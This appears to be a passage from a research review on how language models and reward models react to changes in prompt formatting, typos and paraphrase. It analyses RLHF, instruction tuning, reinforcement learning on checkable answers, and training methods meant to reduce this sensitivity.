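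Here $a$ and $b$ stand for complete responses. The result extends to groups of responses, such as all the ways of saying "Mercury", only if all responses within a group receive the same reward. Otherwise, training has less effect under a format that leads the model towards a poorly rewarded phrasing of the right answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that DPO is based on the same solution, so in the ideal case it has the same limits.

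### When the reward model reacts to form

The formula also shows what happens if the reward model is sensitive to form. Let $G_{\text{ref}}$ be the gap in log-odds between the two formats before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the reward margins of $a$ over $b$ in the two formats. The gap after training is

$$G^* = G_{\text{ref}} + \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\beta}.$$

With a small $\beta$, even a modest preference in the reward model can override the reference model's sensitivity to format, but the reward model's own sensitivity is magnified too. The last row of the table shows the result for $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.3 in both formats. If the margin is instead 0.3 in the first format and −0.1 in the second, the log-odds become +3.5 and −2.5. The gap between formats grows from 2 to 6, and the model strongly favors opposite answers. The two kinds of sensitivity could also cancel out, but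 nothing in the training objective makes this likely.

Reward models react to form. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to prefer the better of two responses. Each change was meant to preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. The maths questions show one cause. The better response originally always put its final answer in a typeset box, while the worse one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two styles could cut accuracy from more than 95% to 73%. The reward models had evidently learned to favour the box, although they still preferred the correct solution in most cases.

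Many of these changes alter the responses as well as the prompt, but the formula covers only changes to the prompt. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt changes and response changes separately on 26 reward models. It checked whether each change lowered a model's average confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the better response being preferred. The table counts the reward models with a statistically significant drop in confidence on chat questions.

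| Change | Altered text | Models with a significant loss (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and similar emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Typos | Prompt | 11 |
| Random username at the end | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link at the end | Prompt | 13 |
| Longer version | Responses | 4 |
| Markdown layout | Responses | 9 |
| Translation with Markdown layout | Responses | 11 |
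| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the models failed on both prompts and responses, but their detailed results support only 15. The assumption that reward ignores form seems roughly right on average for prompt layout, but it is less accurate for typos and stray additions.

These counts probably understate the dependence. The test counts only losses of confidence, but a gain also changes the margin. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, became considerably more confident when the responses were in Markdown, which did not count as a failure. Averages can also hide opposite shifts in the margins on individual questions, and those margins determine whether an answer flips.

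The reward models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety. Contested questions may therefore be especially vulnerable to changes in form, because their reward margins are small to begin with and also vary more.

Zang and colleagues then tested whether a more sensitive reward model produces a worse language model. They took five reward models with low sensitivity and five with high sensitivity, and used each to train one copy of Llama 3 8B on clean data and another on altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 compared the two copies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the copy trained on altered data did against the copy trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This figure looks more precise than it is because the reward models were chosen from the extremes. If the two groups separated perfectly but the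 order within each group were random, the correlation would average about −0.76. The experiment measured answer quality, so it does not show whether the trained models gave the same answer in different formats.

A deliberate search can find rewordings that are much more damaging than random ones. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the reward model's gradients to rewrite response pairs in up to 15 rounds, and reports how often this reverses an initially correct preference. RLHF also optimises the language model against the reward model, so training may exploit the same weaknesses. The search does not show how often a user's ordinary rewording would reverse a preference.

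Developers can make reward models less sensitive to surface changes. Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ by adding $\alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y))^2$ to the training loss. On ordinary chat questions, altering the text then lowered accuracy by 7.9 points instead of 15.3. The training also helped with changes other than paraphrasing, such as typos and added quotation marks. On safety questions the drop also shrank, from 9.2 points to 5.8, but only because accuracy fell more on the unaltered questions (from 84.6% to 78.9%) than on the altered ones (by about two points).

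When Wu and colleagues used the more robust reward model to select or train responses, a model judge preferred the results to those of an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. However, they paraphrased only the responses, because paraphrasing the prompts had worked less well in early trials. So the method does not directly train the reward model to ignore the form of the prompt, as it would need to do to keep $m_1$ and $m_2$ equal.

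### When form carries intent

A model that ignored form altogether would be a poor assistant. In "do NOT delete the logs", the capitals mark the word that matters most. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so changing it can change what the program does. A medical question in clinical shorthand probably comes from a clinician, who will want an answer in clinical terms.

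According to Newsroom America, OpenAI now wants a model's style to adapt to what people prefer, but keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Askell and colleagues advise getting the content of a response right before attending to its form. These positions suggest that a casual prompt may receive a casual reply, but the facts should be the same as in a formal reply.

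Reward models need to make the same distinction. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether they prefer the style that a prompt calls for. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop with teenagers. Five reward models averaged between 63% and 70%. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, had shown no significant loss of confidence under any of the five prompt changes that Zang and colleagues tested. A reward model can thus be robust to accidental changes and still often miss differences that the user intended.

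Style is also hard to separate from facts, because the reference model has learned from text in which the two go together. Suppose its formal replies on some topic are right 90% of the time and its casual ones 70%, and the reward model scores replies on this topic by how well they match the prompt's style, not by whether they are correct. If a formal prompt then produces formal replies 80% of the time and a casual prompt only 10% of the time, accuracy is 86% after the formal prompt and 72% after the casual one. Rewarding casual replies to casual prompts has brought back the base model's forum effect, even though no answer was rewarded for being wrong. A reward for correctness would narrow the difference, provided the reward model could recognise correct answers.

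Simple language is a borderline case, since it may suggest that the user wants a simple explanation. Simplifying usually means leaving out exceptions, and if one of those exceptions applies to the user, the answer has changed in substance as well as style. Spelling mistakes are even weaker evidence that the user wants a simple explanation, since specialists in a hurry make them too. Askell and colleagues want models to treat users as intelligent adults, which is a reason not to give someone a less complete answer because of a typo.

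Adapting style to the prompt does not justify changing the answer to a multiple-choice question, because a letter has no style to adapt. For free-form answers, a fair test has to compare the claims and disregard the wording. Indexes such as POSIX do not do this.

### Reading meaning into accidental details

Training a model to pick up on intent might also create a new kind of sensitivity. A reader who weighs two possible intentions, $I_1$ and $I_2$, given the words $w$ and the form $f$ of a request, should reason as follows:

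$$\frac{P(I_1\mid w,f)}{P(I_2\mid w,f)} = \frac{P(I_1\mid w)}{P(I_2\mid w)} \times \frac{P(f\mid I_1,w)}{P(f\mid I_2,w)}.$$

The last factor is the ratio of how likely this form would be under one intention to how likely it would be under the other. The ratio is far from 1 for the capitals in "do NOT", but it should be almost exactly 1 for a stray tab, because people with either intention are equally likely to leave a stray tab.

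A model has to learn from examples which details of a prompt matter and which are accidental. Instruction training includes many cases where a small detail matters, such as a word limit or a field name, but if the prompts are mostly clean, it includes few where a detail is accidental. A model could then learn to assume that everything in a prompt is there for a reason. That is usually a good assumption for prompts from a careful writer, but a bad one for prompts typed in a hurry or generated automatically from a template.

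The evidence that models look for the user's intent in incidental formatting is indirect. Su and colleagues found that accuracy rose when the prompt named the character that separated the examples, which would make sense if the models had been looking for some other meaning in it. Zang and colleagues found that adding a random web link to the end of a request lowered the confidence of half the reward models they tested. If the user had included the link on purpose, a reply that ignored it would be incomplete. But the irrelevant text could have distracted the models without their inferring anything about what the user wanted.

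The two explanations lead to different predictions about alignment training. If training only makes models better at ignoring noise, their answers should become more consistent under every kind of surface change. If it also teaches them to look for a purpose in every detail, their answers should become more consistent when typos damage the question, but less consistent when an accidental feature of the prompt resembles an instruction. Averaging over all the changes could hide this difference.

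## Comparisons of models before and after alignment training

Developers often release a base model together with a chat or instruct version, which makes it easy to compare models before and after tuning, but the results conflict. The tuned version was steadier in 14 of 15 pairs on Qin and colleagues' interaction index, which tracks how combinations of words affect the answer. POSIX, which tracks the probabilities of whole responses, showed tuned versions to be steadier in some tests and far less steady in others. A survey experiment from 2023 found that models with RLHF reacted less to loaded wording but more to typos. The results disagree partly because the measures differ and partly because the models in each released pair differ in much more than RLHF.

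### Released base and chat models

Chatterjee and colleagues calculated POSIX for five base models from 2023 and 2024 and their tuned versions. They used MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca collection, such as "Explain the concept of cognitive biases". Each prompt had 20 versions with new templates, 20 with typos and 20 paraphrases. The table gives POSIX before and after tuning, with higher numbers meaning more sensitivity.

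| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, typos | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, typos | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.16 → 0.86 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
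| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.20 → 0.53 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

An index of 0.25 means that switching to an equivalent prompt typically changes the probability of each token in a response by a factor of about 1.3. At 0.66 the factor is about 1.9.

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that tuning does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. In their table, the tuned versions were less sensitive to new templates in eight of ten comparisons but more sensitive to typos and paraphrases in 18 of 20, although some of those differences are tiny. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if tuning taught models to look for a purpose in every detail of a prompt.

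The advantage on templates did not carry over to a third test, Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. For every pair of models, the index moved in the opposite direction from MMLU. Mistral's index fell from 0.97 to 0.54, while the other four rose, for example from 0.73 to 0.99 for Llama 2 7B.

Adding one worked example to the prompt also changed how base and tuned models compared. On MMLU, the example reduced the Mistral base model's sensitivity index for templates from 1.22 to 0.20, but the instruct version's only fell from 1.46 to 1.39. For paraphrases, the Llama 2 7B base model was more sensitive than its chat version without the example (0.16 against 0.14) and less sensitive with it (0.04 against 0.06). A question with no examples is an especially vague prompt for a base model, so comparisons without examples tend to make tuned models look better.

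Qin and colleagues attribute their result to supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that chat models can tell the template from the question because they learn from instructions and dialogues, whereas base models learn from raw text. This is plausible, but many of the chat models in their pairs have also had RLHF. Tuned models had the same advantage on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the Alpaca results.

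### Loaded wording and typos in surveys

Survey researchers know that some changes to a question sway people's answers and others don't. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested models with both kinds of change in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They built 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, using opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel.

Five changes to a question are known to sway people's answers: making a neutral question leading ("Wouldn't you agree that…?"), asking whether to forbid something instead of whether to allow it, reversing the order of the options, adding a "don't know" option, and adding or removing a middle option. Three kinds of typo served as the harmless changes: wrong letters, two swapped letters within a word, and words with all the inner letters scrambled. Each model answered each version 50 times at a temperature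 of 1.

The main comparison is between the Llama 2 base models, released in 2023, and their chat versions, which were trained with both instruction tuning and RLHF. The table shows how many percentage points the models' answers shifted under alterations that sway people. Positive numbers mark shifts in the same direction as people's, and parentheses mark shifts that are not statistically significant.

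| Alteration | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | 1.9 | (1.1) | −11.9 | (1.9) | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| "Forbid" for "allow" | −60.4 | (−7.1) | −55.1 | (−7.3) | −42.2 | (4.0) |
| Options reversed | 24.9 | −9.8 | 45.8 | −9.3 | 5.1 | (−0.5) |
| "Don't know" added | 4.3 | (−1.3) | 4.1 | (−0.2) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Middle option changed | (1.1) | 20.1 | −3.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 26.5 |

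Except for the middle option, the base models' answers usually shifted more than the chat models' did. Tjuatja and colleagues describe the chat models as less sensitive to changes that induce bias. But the largest gap, in the "forbid" row, probably has little to do with loaded words. The chat models may simply have had a weaker preference for option A, which is "yes" in both the "allow" and "forbid" questions. The score is the share of "no" answers to the "allow" question minus the share of "yes" answers to the "forbid" question. A model that picks A 80% of the time, whatever the question, therefore scores 20 − 80 = −60, almost exactly the 7B base model's result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such a preference for A in models' answers to census questions.

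The rewritten questions are not always equivalent to the originals. In one published pair, the first question is about advertisers using facial recognition to see how people respond to displays, and the second is about companies using it to track employees' attendance, so a model that answers both the same way has not shown robustness to wording.

Typos are the better test of surface sensitivity, and the chat models were more sensitive to them. Tjuatja and colleagues report 29 settings in which typos significantly changed the answers of both a base model and its chat version. The chat model's answers changed more in 23 of them, and its effects were on average 81% larger. Their detailed results show the same pattern but contain only 20 such settings, with the chat model's answers changing more in 17. Three of the 20 appear twice because two of the tests use the same questions. In one case,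 scrambled letters shifted the 13B chat model's answers by 23 points and its base model's by six.

All 20 settings come from the 7B and 13B models. Judging from the published decimals, these two chat models answered up to 271 misspelled questions per test, while the base models mostly answered 50, which made it easier for the chat models' shifts to reach significance. At 70B, where both models answered the same number of questions, typos had a significant effect in three of 12 distinct settings for the chat model and in one for the base model.

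It is doubtful that RLHF caused even this difference. The experiment included Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF. Typos also changed Solar's answers significantly in three of the 12 settings, and its answers also did not shift significantly when "forbid" replaced "allow". Instruction tuning alone could therefore explain both findings at this size, though Solar and the chat model were trained on different data.

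Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier research on reading to claim that people would answer the misspelled questions the same way as the correctly spelled ones. They did not test this on people, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one for mild typos. The models are also three years old, so the results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would handle a misspelled survey.

### More confident models can look more sensitive

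Training can make a model more confident without changing its preferred answer under any prompt. Sensitivity measured from probabilities or sampled answers will still change.

Suppose a model chooses between answers $a$ and $b$, and training triples its log-odds under every prompt. The table shows two questions, each asked with two equivalent prompts, before and after training. The fourth column gives the difference in how often the model picks $a$ when it samples.

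| Question | Log-odds of $a$ | Probability of $a$ | Shift in sampled answers | POSIX | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before | +0.5 and −0.5 | 62% and 38% | 24 points | 0.50 | $a$ and $b$ |
| 1, after | +1.5 and −1.5 | 82% and 18% | 64 points | 1.50 | $a$ and $b$ |
| 2, before | +1 and +3 | 73% and 95% | 22 points | 0.26 | $a$ and $a$ |
| 2, after | +3 and +9 | 95% and 99.99% | 5 points | 0.05 | $a$ and $a$ |

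Measured sensitivity roughly triples on question 1, where the prompts already led to different answers, and nearly disappears on question 2, where they led to the same answer. A person who always receives the model's preferred answer would notice no change on either question.

This may explain part of the split in the POSIX results. Chatterjee and colleagues used 30-token replies for Alpaca, and two paraphrases of an open request rarely produce the same 30 tokens. A more confident model gives a lower probability to any wording other than its own, so its index rises even if both replies say the same thing. Answers to multiple-choice questions vary less in wording, and the index can fall when the templates lead to the same letter. This explanation doesn't fully account for Mistral, whose index for templates rose on MMLU and fell on Big-Bench Hard.

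The survey results have the same weakness, because they are based on shifts in sampled answers. When typos were added to the neutral versions of the leading questions, the shifts varied from question to question 1.3 to 2.3 times as much for the 70B chat model as for the base model, by a rough calculation from the p-values. Sharper probabilities should produce larger swings in both directions, but real changes of preference would too.

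The interaction index avoids most of this problem. Tripling the log-odds triples the effect of every word combination, but the index's rescaling cancels this exactly when there are two answer options and approximately when there are more. Greater confidence therefore does not explain why tuned models looked steadier on that index. POSIX, unlike the interaction index, penalises a model for being sure of its own phrasing, which may be one reason why Qin and colleagues and Chatterjee and colleagues disagree about open-ended tasks.

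### Instruction tuning without RLHF

To separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF, Chatterjee and colleagues trained two of the base models on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, without RLHF. The table compares the resulting models with the base and released chat versions on POSIX.

| Test | Llama 2 7B base | FLAN only | Chat | Mistral 7B base | FLAN only | Instruct |
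|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, templates | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| MMLU, typos | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Alpaca, templates | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Alpaca, typos | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Alpaca, paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

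Training on FLAN lowered sensitivity to templates on both tests but raised sensitivity to typos, so these opposite effects can occur without RLHF. Sensitivity to MMLU templates fell sharply, probably because FLAN, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, contains many multiple-choice questions in many templates.

The POSIX paper reports that the chat versions are less sensitive than the FLAN-only models in most cases, except on MMLU templates. Its figures also show an exception on Alpaca paraphrases, where the Llama 2 chat version scores 0.66 and the FLAN-only model 0.27 (higher POSIX scores mean more sensitivity). Mistral shows a slight difference in the same direction. The Llama 2 difference may not be due to RLHF, because the released chat model did not start from the FLAN-only model and its instruction data were different. If FLAN taught short, uniform replies and the chat data taught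 long, varied ones, the chat model would have a higher POSIX score even without RLHF.

The way instruction tuning weighs the text also seems to matter. The usual method raises the probability of the response tokens and ignores the prompt tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave each kind its own weight. For a prompt with tokens $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and a response with tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the model minimises, up to a factor for length,

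$$-\lambda_p \sum_j \log P(p_j \mid p_{<j}) \;-\; \lambda_r \sum_j \log P(r_j \mid p, r_{<j}).$$

The usual method sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. The researchers trained five base models with one to eight billion parameters on three datasets, using 35 combinations of weights, for a total of 525 training runs. They then measured POSIX on altered Alpaca prompts.

The usual weights gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, but that is no worse than chance, since 35 combinations of weights were compared. Stronger evidence against the usual weights is that they often left a model more sensitive than its base version, as happened with Llama 3 8B on all three datasets, and that lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight on the response makes a model overfit to common response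 patterns.

The measure again limits the conclusion, because a rise in POSIX does not necessarily mean that the content of the replies changes more. In the Gemma and Llama models, the usual tuning method left the average probability of the training responses roughly unchanged. This is weak evidence against a general rise in confidence, because people and other models wrote those responses, and a tuned model could still have come to assign much higher probability to its own. The training and test data also overlap, since one of the three datasets is a cleaned version of Alpaca. Models trained on it had probably seen the original test prompts but not the altered ones.

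### One model before and after fine-tuning

Choi avoids mismatched pairs by measuring the same model before and after training. The task was to rank passages by whether they answer a search query. Choi trained each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs under one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten other wordings of the instruction. The ranking score, nDCG@10, is 100 when the most relevant passages fill the top ten places in the right order. The table gives the score's standard deviation across the ten wordings, with the results after training averaged over three runs.

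| Model | Before | After, brief instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller Qwen models. They also had the most room to improve. Before training, the 1.7B model's score ranged from 20 to 48 depending on the wording. For Qwen3 8B, the change in sensitivity is not distinguishable from zero with either training instruction, but the difference between the two instructions is statistically reliable and appeared in all three runs. After training with the detailed instruction, this model scored lower than before on two of the ten wordings, including the plain question "Does the passage answer the query?", and higher on the other eight.

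Under the detailed instruction, the model must reject passages that only touch on the topic. A model trained with it may have learned to depend on such criteria and so do worse when a short prompt omits them. Three training instructions are too few to test this idea, and Choi does not claim to know which feature of the instruction matters. The same difference was weaker in Gemma and absent in Mistral.

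These comparisons are cleaner than any of the released pairs, but narrower in scope. All five models had gone through instruction tuning before Choi's experiment, so it shows the effect of further training on one task, not of turning a base model into an assistant. A model trained on a single task can also become more consistent across wordings by relying less on the instruction. The ten test wordings could not reveal this because they all ask for the same judgment. An instruction to mark the passages that do *not* answer the query would have shown whether the model still followed the instruction.

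### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this training when it starts directly from a base model, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that the prompt template explains much of the apparent progress.

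The first experiment tested two base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family on five sets of maths problems. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside marked sections before it answers. The Qwen template uses the family's chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent before any reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Four worked examples | R1 template | Qwen template | Question alone |
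|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.7 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.8 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 38.2 |

Both models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' pretraining text included questions joined directly to answers, so a bare question resembled that text. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer a question instead of continuing it when they had a suitable template. The 7B model solved 38% of the problems without a template, so its score of zero with the R1 template can't be due to a lack of mathematical knowledge. Many of its replies may not have included an answer that the program could read.

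Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with each template. When trained on a suitable set of problems, all three versions reached about 40%. This was a gain of 32 points with the R1 template but only seven without a template. About 25 of the 32 points therefore came from restoring an ability the model had already shown when given the question alone.

This fits the log-odds derivation for RLHF. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which corresponds to letting $\beta$ shrink to zero, and the checking program gives a correct answer the same reward in every template. Initial differences between templates should then disappear, as long as the model sometimes finds a right answer to reinforce. In practice the range of training problems also mattered, since with the R1 template, scores levelled off lower when that range was narrow.

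However, this comparison is between three models, each trained with a single template, so similar final scores do not show that training made any one model insensitive to the template. A model trained with the R1 template might still do badly with another one.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The official chat template sharply lowered the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Even rewards assigned at random raised the model's accuracy.

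Memorisation complicates the result. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word for 55% of them, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, only training with correct rewards steadily improved its performance. A memorised problem may be easier to recall when it appears as it did in the training text, so a template could reduce accuracy more on MATH-500 than on new problems.

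### What a clean comparison would need

A clean test would start from one base model and save a copy after instruction tuning and another after RLHF or DPO, with the data known at each stage. The preference stage would need a control because it adds new text as well as a new method. For example, one copy could be trained with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and another trained to imitate only the preferred ones. If only the DPO copy became less sensitive to formatting, its data alone could not explain the change. Each stage should be run several times to estimate how much of a difference is due to chance, especially when effects are as small as those in Choi's 8B model.

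The choice of template is harder, because no neutral one exists. Tjuatja and colleagues gave every model the same plain prompt, which resembles a base model's training text more than a chat model's. Using a chat template for both models can handicap the base model instead, as the Qwen results show. The fairest solution is probably to test each model in both formats, with and without a worked example, and report the results separately.

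Researchers could account for differences in confidence by counting how often the preferred answer changes under greedy decoding. For free-form replies, a model judge with access to the correct answer would have to decide whether the content changed. Researchers could also rescale the log-odds of each copy of the model so that all copies are equally confident on average before comparing probabilities. Reporting results separately for easy and contested questions would test the derivation's prediction that RLHF makes answers more stable where people clearly prefer one response and has little effect elsewhere. Some altered prompts should ask for something different, so that a model can't score well by ignoring its instructions.

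Much of the material for such a test already exists. Chatterjee and colleagues ran DPO on all 525 of their instruction-tuned models using the same preference data, but their main sensitivity results cover only the models before DPO. Testing the DPO-trained versions on the same altered prompts would show how preference training changes sensitivity, at least for models with up to eight billion parameters.

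## Training and prompting methods meant to remove the dependence

Released base and chat models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what ordinary training leaves out. Changing only the training method gives cleaner evidence. If a model trained on many forms of each task depends less on form than a copy trained on one form, and nothing else differs, then training on one form did not make the model as robust as it could have been. A method that fails to reduce the dependence is less informative, because a better one might still work.

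The broadest comparison is *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh. It tests four approaches, each of which optimises something different.

### What each approach optimises

The simplest approach is to put every training example into several templates without changing the training objective. The model learns to give the correct response a high probability under each template. The objective does not directly reward agreement between templates, so agreement comes about only if the model learns to answer correctly in all of them.

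PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) adds a penalty for disagreement. Let $p$ and $q$ be the model's next-token probabilities under two templates, averaged over the tokens of the response. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{m_v}+\tfrac12\sum_v q_v\log\frac{q_v}{m_v},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

If the model assigns 90% to A and 10% to B under one template and 50% to each under the other, the divergence is 0.10. The divergence is 0 whenever the two distributions match, even if both favour the wrong answer, so the model still has to learn the correct answer from the ordinary objective.

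CoIN works on the model's hidden states. Let $h$ be the state for a question in one template, $h^+$ the state for the same question in another template, and $h^-$ the state for a different question with a different answer. With $s$ for the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ for a constant, CoIN adds the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{h^-}e^{s(h,h^-)/\tau}}.$$

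The loss falls as the two versions of a question move closer to each other than to different questions. One of the different questions always uses the same template as $h$, so grouping prompts by layout does not lower the loss.

Sadrieh's own approach changes how the model combines its updates. A gradient lists, for every parameter, the direction and size of the change that would most reduce the loss. Training normally averages the gradients from all phrasings, and opposite entries cancel. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES merges them in three steps:

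1. Compute a separate gradient for each phrasing, and set the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the entries and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign.

If three phrasings give a parameter the entries +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, the plain average is +0.03. The total is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages the two positive entries and gets +0.25. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random instead of dropping the smallest.

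### Results on four models

Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose task types did not appear in the training data. The human-written prompt templates differ in wording and structure. Sadrieh trained all the parameters of the two small models. For the two models with eight billion parameters, Sadrieh used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

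The thesis first asks whether some templates are simply bad or whether different templates fail on different questions. For each question, take the gap between its best and worst template, and average these gaps over the questions. Then take the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores. The interaction fraction is

$$1-\frac{\text{gap between average scores}}{\text{average gap per question}}.$$

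In the earlier four-question example, both formats scored 75% but disagreed on half of the questions, so the fraction is 1 − 0/0.5, or 100%. Across Sadrieh's models and datasets, the fraction averaged 54%. Comparing the best and worst templates would therefore miss more than half of the variation on individual questions. A high fraction does not prove that particular templates suit particular questions, because the fraction would also be close to 100% for a model that guessed at random. Its guesses would differ from template to template while its average accuracy stayed about the same.

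The table gives two numbers for each model. The first is the average overlap between the model's written answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second is the variance of a question's score across templates, counting only questions the model could answer under at least one template.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template (mean of three choices) | 48.2 / 0.128 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
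| Many templates, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

Varied data raised scores the most but barely reduced the variance. Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance in the two small models, but scored about two points lower than shuffled templates on Llama and less than one point lower on Qwen. The gap between the best and worst templates hardly changed. The advantage mostly disappeared in the larger models. Sadrieh suspects that merging entry by entry does not suit LoRA's matrices, but the larger models differ in both size and training method, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

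The halving also depends on the scoring method. When Sadrieh scored the permitted answer the model found most probable, instead of the answer it wrote, Prompt-TIES had a variance of 0.151 on the small Llama, compared with 0.165 for shuffled templates. On the small Qwen, the two were almost equal (0.063 and 0.064). Sadrieh prefers to score written answers because users see those, and argues that capable models have little room to improve under the other method. But the small models were right only 46% to 50% of the time under that method, so a lack of room to improve does not explain the difference between the two methods' results. Merging may do more to stabilize how a small model writes its answer than which answer it ranks first.

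The evidence for conflicting gradients is also less striking than it sounds. In the small Llama, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters, but the gradients agreed fairly well overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. If their entries follow a bell curve, at least two of four gradients with that similarity will disagree in sign on about 57% of parameters, and at least two of five on about 64%. Any given pair would disagree on only about a third. A better measure of the conflict's importance is how much the gradients cancel when averaged, which reduced their length by about a fifth.

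### Familiar and unfamiliar forms

Sadrieh also tested the models on new examples of the training tasks, in templates that the mixed-template models had seen. In this test, training the small Llama on all the templates instead of only the first cut the variance by 58%, compared with 23% on new tasks with new templates. For the small Qwen, the reductions were 52% and 7%. Training on varied templates therefore reduced the dependence left by ordinary training on one template, but mostly for the templates and tasks in the training data.

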